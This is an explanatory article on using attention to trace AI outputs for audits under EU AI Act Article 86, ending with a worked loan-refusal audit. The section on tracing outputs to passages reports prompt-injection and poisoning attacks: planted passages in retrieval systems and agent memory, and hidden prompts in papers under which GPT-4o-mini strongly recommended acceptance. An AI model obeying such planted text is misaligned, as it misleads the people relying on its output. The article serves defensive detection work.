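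Article 86 does not specify a technical method. An attribution can help identify the main elements of a decision, but it does not show what part the system played in the procedure. An auditor has to ask the lender whether an employee reviewed the refusal or simply passed it on.

The right applies to nearly all the systems in the Act's Annex III, including those for recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, as the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and none of the exceptions mentions Article 86. But a 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Formally, the right already applies, but applicants may struggle to use it until the classification rules also apply. Older guidance, such as a 2025 consumer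 manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, gives only the August date.

Under the amendment published on EUR-Lex, the Act covers a high-risk system that was in use before the classification date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Developers of high-risk systems have a related duty to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. For Annex III systems, this duty also starts on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. A heatmap whose brightest token is the same for every applicant would do little to help a lender interpret the output.

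### Tracing an output to a passage

TracLLM, Wang and colleagues' method for finding planted passages, reruns the model on many versions of the context, which can take minutes. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is faster and is the strongest case for using attention. It scores each passage by the attention from the model's answer to that passage.

The simplest such score averages the attention over all heads, layers, answer tokens and passage tokens. The researchers found two problems with it. Most of the attention to a passage falls on a few tokens, often full stops, so the other tokens mainly add noise. When several passages support the same answer, the attention is also divided among them. For example, if *m* tokens have identical keys, none of them can get more than 1/*m* of a head's attention.

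AttnTrace therefore averages only each passage's most-attended tokens, and repeats the measurement on random subsets of the context. Let $a_i(C)$ be the average attention on token *i* when the context consists of the passages in *C*. For passage *t*,

$$e(C,t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K\text{ of }t} a_i(C), \qquad \text{score}_t=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b\,:\,t\in C_b} e(C_b,t)$$

where $C_1,\dots,C_B$ are the subsets. By default *K* is 5, *B* is 30 and each subset holds 40% of the passages. If an attacker has planted five passages with the same false answer, an average subset contains only two of them, so each one gets more attention.

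The printed formula has a small flaw. It divides by 30, although each passage appears in only about 12 of the 30 subsets. A passage that happens to appear in 15 would score about 25% higher for that reason alone. An auditor can avoid this by dividing by the number of subsets that contain the passage.

On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the researchers used the PoisonedRAG attack to plant five malicious passages per question in a knowledge base, and the model received 50 retrieved passages. On MuSiQue, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into a context of about 11,000 words. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of those that were malicious.

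| Method | HotpotQA precision | Seconds | MuSiQue precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.27 | 27.1 | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Average attention | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135.3 | 0.94 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.99 | 21.7 |

On HotpotQA, recall (the share of malicious passages found) equals precision for every method in the table. AttnTrace is clearly more accurate than TracLLM on this dataset, and much faster. On planted instructions, AttnTrace is still faster, but its lead in accuracy is smaller, and on one such dataset, NarrativeQA, both methods had a precision of 0.96.

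These scores compare the named passages with the planted ones, which may not be exactly the ones that caused the answer. But Wang and colleagues also removed the named passages and ran the model again. With three planted passages per question on the NQ dataset, the attack succeeded 49% of the time before removal and 4% after, compared with 6% when nothing had been planted. The removed passages therefore included the cause in nearly all cases. They also included some the attacker hadn't planted, since the method named five and the attacker planted only three. An auditor who needs to accuse a particular source should remove the named passages one at a time and in groups, and rerun the model each time.

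An attacker might try to write a passage that controls the answer but draws little attention. Wang and colleagues optimised passages for both aims together, and AttnTrace still ranked the malicious passage first whenever the attack worked. They ran this test on one model and one dataset.

They also tried the method on an AI agent that works with electronic health records. They planted three malicious texts in the agent's memory and had it retrieve 50 texts per query. They report that AttnTrace found the planted texts with high precision and recall. Another test concerned peer review. Nikkei journalists had found that papers by researchers from 14 universities contained hidden prompts telling AI reviewers to be positive. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to review a paper with such a prompt, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace searched the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds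 and ranked the segment with the hidden prompt first. In both tests the researchers knew which texts were responsible for the output, but an auditor of a hospital's system would not, and the output might have no single cause.

Conversations with agents add another difficulty, because a false statement in the last reply may come from an earlier reply, which came from a web page or a tool's output. *Tokengeist* (2026) handles this by tracing each source back to its own sources, using average attention, AttnTrace or another method at each step. Errors can accumulate. If each step finds the right source 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a three-step chain is correct throughout about 73% of the time.

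### Why sinks matter less for passages

The beginning-of-sequence token belongs to no passage, so a method that only compares passages never ranks it. Its large share of attention doesn't affect the comparison within a head, because the softmax divides every token's weight by the same total, and a stronger sink shrinks all the passages' weights by the same factor. The sink is useful when averaging over heads. A head with no relevant information to gather may give the sink 99% of its attention, which leaves only 1% for the passages, so that head hardly affects the average. Rescaling each head's remaining weights to sum to one would remove this advantage, because such heads would then count as much as the others.

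Full stops inside the passages are also less of a problem. Suppose that a longer loan application contains the sentences "The applicant rents a flat." and "The applicant defaulted in 2019." The position where the auditor reads the decision gives 80% of its attention to the beginning-of-sequence token and the rest to these sentences.

| Attention | Sentence about renting | Sentence about the default |
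|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Most-attended word | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Each of the other four words | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average over all six tokens | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Average over the top two tokens | 0.015 | 0.045 |

When the auditor ranks tokens, the beginning-of-sequence token comes first and a full stop second, and the applicant learns nothing from either. Ranking sentences instead puts the sentence about the default first. Its score is about twice that of the next sentence, and three times as high when the auditor averages only the top two tokens.

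Both sentences have a full stop, so attention that goes to full stops regardless of content raises both scores. The scores differ because one full stop gets extra attention. Wang and colleagues suspect that models use these tokens to gather information about the sentence, which fits the GPT-2 punctuation experiment described earlier. If so, the attention lands on the right sentence but the wrong token, which matters only when the auditor wants to identify the specific word.

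Scoring whole passages doesn't remove the problem entirely. A table full of line breaks may contain more attention sinks than a paragraph of prose, and a passage near the start may draw attention because of its position. An auditor can check for both by asking the model an unrelated question about the same context. If a passage still scores highly, the cause is probably something other than its relevance.

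### Learning which heads to trust

Some heads follow the evidence for an answer and others don't, yet plain averaging counts them equally. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, proposed AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head. For a source *s*, such as a sentence or a single token, let $a_{lh}(s)$ be the attention that head *h* of layer *l* gives to its tokens, summed over the source and averaged over the answer. The source's score is

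$$\tau_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s)$$

where the coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ says how far to rely on that head.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and ran 32 ablations on each. In each ablation, they blocked attention to a random subset of the sources, half of them on average, and recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked these probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

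One example shows what the coefficients add to average attention. Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the shortest field goal by a football player. Phi-3.5-mini's answer gave 21 yards and listed the distances of the player's three field goals. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token in the match report. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the answer, as did a method that ran 256 ablations on that one example.

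Across their tests, AT2 did better than average attention and a gradient score, and about as well as running many ablations for every answer. Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those from the task itself. Wang and colleagues got less favourable results, with AT2 beating average attention on MuSiQue (0.87 compared with 0.77) but losing to it on HotpotQA (0.66 compared with 0.75). They suggest that the useful heads differ between tasks, and that AT2 still does worse when several passages divide the attention. An auditor who wants to use AT2 should therefore check it against a few ablations on cases like those in the audit.

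AT2 does not handle attention sinks differently from other tokens. Its ablations only block the sources that researchers want to score, so they never block a beginning-of-sequence token outside those sources. Each coefficient also applies to a whole head. If a head with a high coefficient attends to a full stop instead of the word "defaulted", that attention raises the score of the full stop rather than the word.

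### Closed models and their substitutes

Users of a closed model can't see its attention weights, but an auditor can give an open model the same context and answer, and use its attention weights instead. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B for the outputs of GPT-5 and several other models. On MuSiQue, with three planted instructions, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers, compared with 93% for Llama's own. Removing the passages AttnTrace identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This drop is more convincing than the 92% because it was measured on the closed model itself.

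A planted instruction is an easy case, since most models react to it strongly. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested substitutes on ordinary questions. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, where a model reads a passage and answers yes or no. As the output they used the log-odds,

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{yes}\mid x)-\log P(\text{no}\mid x)$$

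which an auditor can compute for any model whose interface returns the probabilities of likely tokens. They removed one sentence or word at a time, recorded the change in $\ell$, and measured how well one model's changes predicted another's. An agreement of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

| Median agreement on BoolQ ($r^2$) | By sentence | By word |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
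| Effects of removing text | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.816 |
| Maximum attention | 0.859 | 0.602 |

The attention rows cover only open models. Models that give the same answer often disagree about which sentences the answer depends on, and they disagree far more about which words. Their attention maps agree much more closely, and for average attention and rollout, that agreement hardly differs between sentences and words.

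That agreement is no reason to trust a substitute's attention map. In the sentence test, an open model's average attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the effects of removing text. This may be partly because attention weights are never negative, while removing text can have a positive or negative effect. Sinks may help explain why the maps agree so well. If every model attends to the same opening tokens and full stops, the maps will look alike even if the models use the content differently.

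A substitute model works better when the evidence is concentrated. Chlenski and colleagues removed sentences from the input of Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which passage sentence most affected GPT-4o's answer. For the third of the questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen named the right sentence 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and chance would give 29%. For the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not help identify when its attributions were reliable.

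The safest use of a substitute is therefore to make a shortlist. The auditor can find candidate sentences with the open model, then remove or replace each one in the closed model's input and measure the effect. This also reduces the number of paid queries. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces return no probabilities. For such models, an auditor can run each version of the input several times and count how often the decision changes, but detecting small effects will take many runs.

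For a loan application, the shortlist should consist of sentences. Suppose a lender's closed model refused an applicant, and a substitute model's attribution map clearly highlights the word "defaulted". The claim that the lender's model refused the applicant because of that single word would still need to be tested on the lender's model.

### Checking for a protected attribute

The best evidence for using attention in this kind of check comes from content moderation. The hate speech tests in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* suggest that an auditor can use attention to choose which loan refusals to examine first. But low attention to a forbidden feature does not show that the model did not use it, because attention maps can be made to mislead.

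To test for an effect, the auditor can change the attribute and rerun the model, for example by replacing "woman" with "man" in several hundred real applications and recording the change in the log-odds of refusal. The auditor should report the spread of the changes and how many decisions flipped, as well as the average, because opposite changes can cancel out. If the replacement raises the log-odds by 0.2 in half the applications and lowers them by 0.2 in the other half, the average change is zero, although the model uses gender in every case.

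Even if replacing a word left the output unchanged for every application, the finding would cover only that word. A first name, a former school or a period of parental leave can also indicate gender. The auditor can change several of these details together but should list them, because the finding does not extend to details that stayed the same.

### An audit procedure and the loan refusal

An auditor who can access a model's internals can examine a single decision in six steps. The loan example shows what each step yields.

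1. Measure the sink mass. For each token and head, average the attention that the token receives from later positions, then repeat this on unrelated applications. A token that keeps a large share throughout is a sink. In the loan example, the beginning-of-sequence token D receives 80% of the attention from both words.

2. Test whether the sink carries content, by swapping its content while leaving it in place. D is identical in every application, so it needs no swap, but blocking attention to it still raises the output from 0.35 to 1.75.

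3. Report the attention scores with the sink and without it. With D, the scores are 80% for D, 15% for "renting" and 5% for "defaulted". Without D, they are 75% and 25% for the two words, and the report should add that these describe only a fifth of the attention.

4. Add a method that uses value vectors or gradients. Multiplying the weights by the values gives 43% for "renting" and 57% for "defaulted", which reverses the order of the words.

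5. Confirm the top findings by intervention, with the sink left in place. Replacing "defaulted" with "repaid" lowers the output from 0.35 to 0.10.

6. State what the audit did not test.

The fifth step can change the ranking again. Suppose that "owning" has a value of −1 and receives the same attention as "renting". Replacing "renting" with "owning" then lowers the output to 0.05, a larger drop than replacing "defaulted" produced. The ranking changes because step 4 compares each word with a value of zero, whereas the interventions compare it with a real alternative. "Defaulted" contributed more to the refusal, but owning a home would have helped this applicant more than having repaid the loan.

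It also matters whether the decision would have changed. If the lender's system refuses any application with an output above 0.20, either replacement alone would have led to approval. Both facts are then main elements of the decision, and their exact order matters less. An entry in the audit file could read:

> The system refused this application because its output of 0.35 was above the threshold of 0.20. Changing "defaulted" to "repaid" lowered the output to 0.10, and changing "renting" to "owning" lowered it to 0.05, so either change alone would have led to approval. Attention alone ranked "renting" above "defaulted", but attention multiplied by the value vectors reversed that order. The beginning-of-sequence token received 80% of the attention. It is the same in every application, so it is not a reason for this refusal, but removing it raises the output to 1.75. The audit covered one application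 and one alternative for each word. It did not test protected attributes, other wordings or both changes together.

The auditor can shorten the procedure for passages in a long context. Comparing passages already excludes the beginning-of-sequence token, so two main checks remain. The first is to score the passages again with an unrelated question, which identifies passages that score high for any prompt. The second is to remove the top-scoring passages from the input and rerun the model that produced the output. If the output stays the same, the auditor should look for other passages with the same content before concluding that the context was not the cause.

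The applicant needs much less detail than the audit file contains. The lender could write that the automated assessment counted the past default and the rented home against the application, and that it would have recommended approval if the applicant had repaid the loan or owned a home, with everything else the same. To meet the other half of Article 86, the lender would also have to say who made the final decision and how much weight they gave the assessment.
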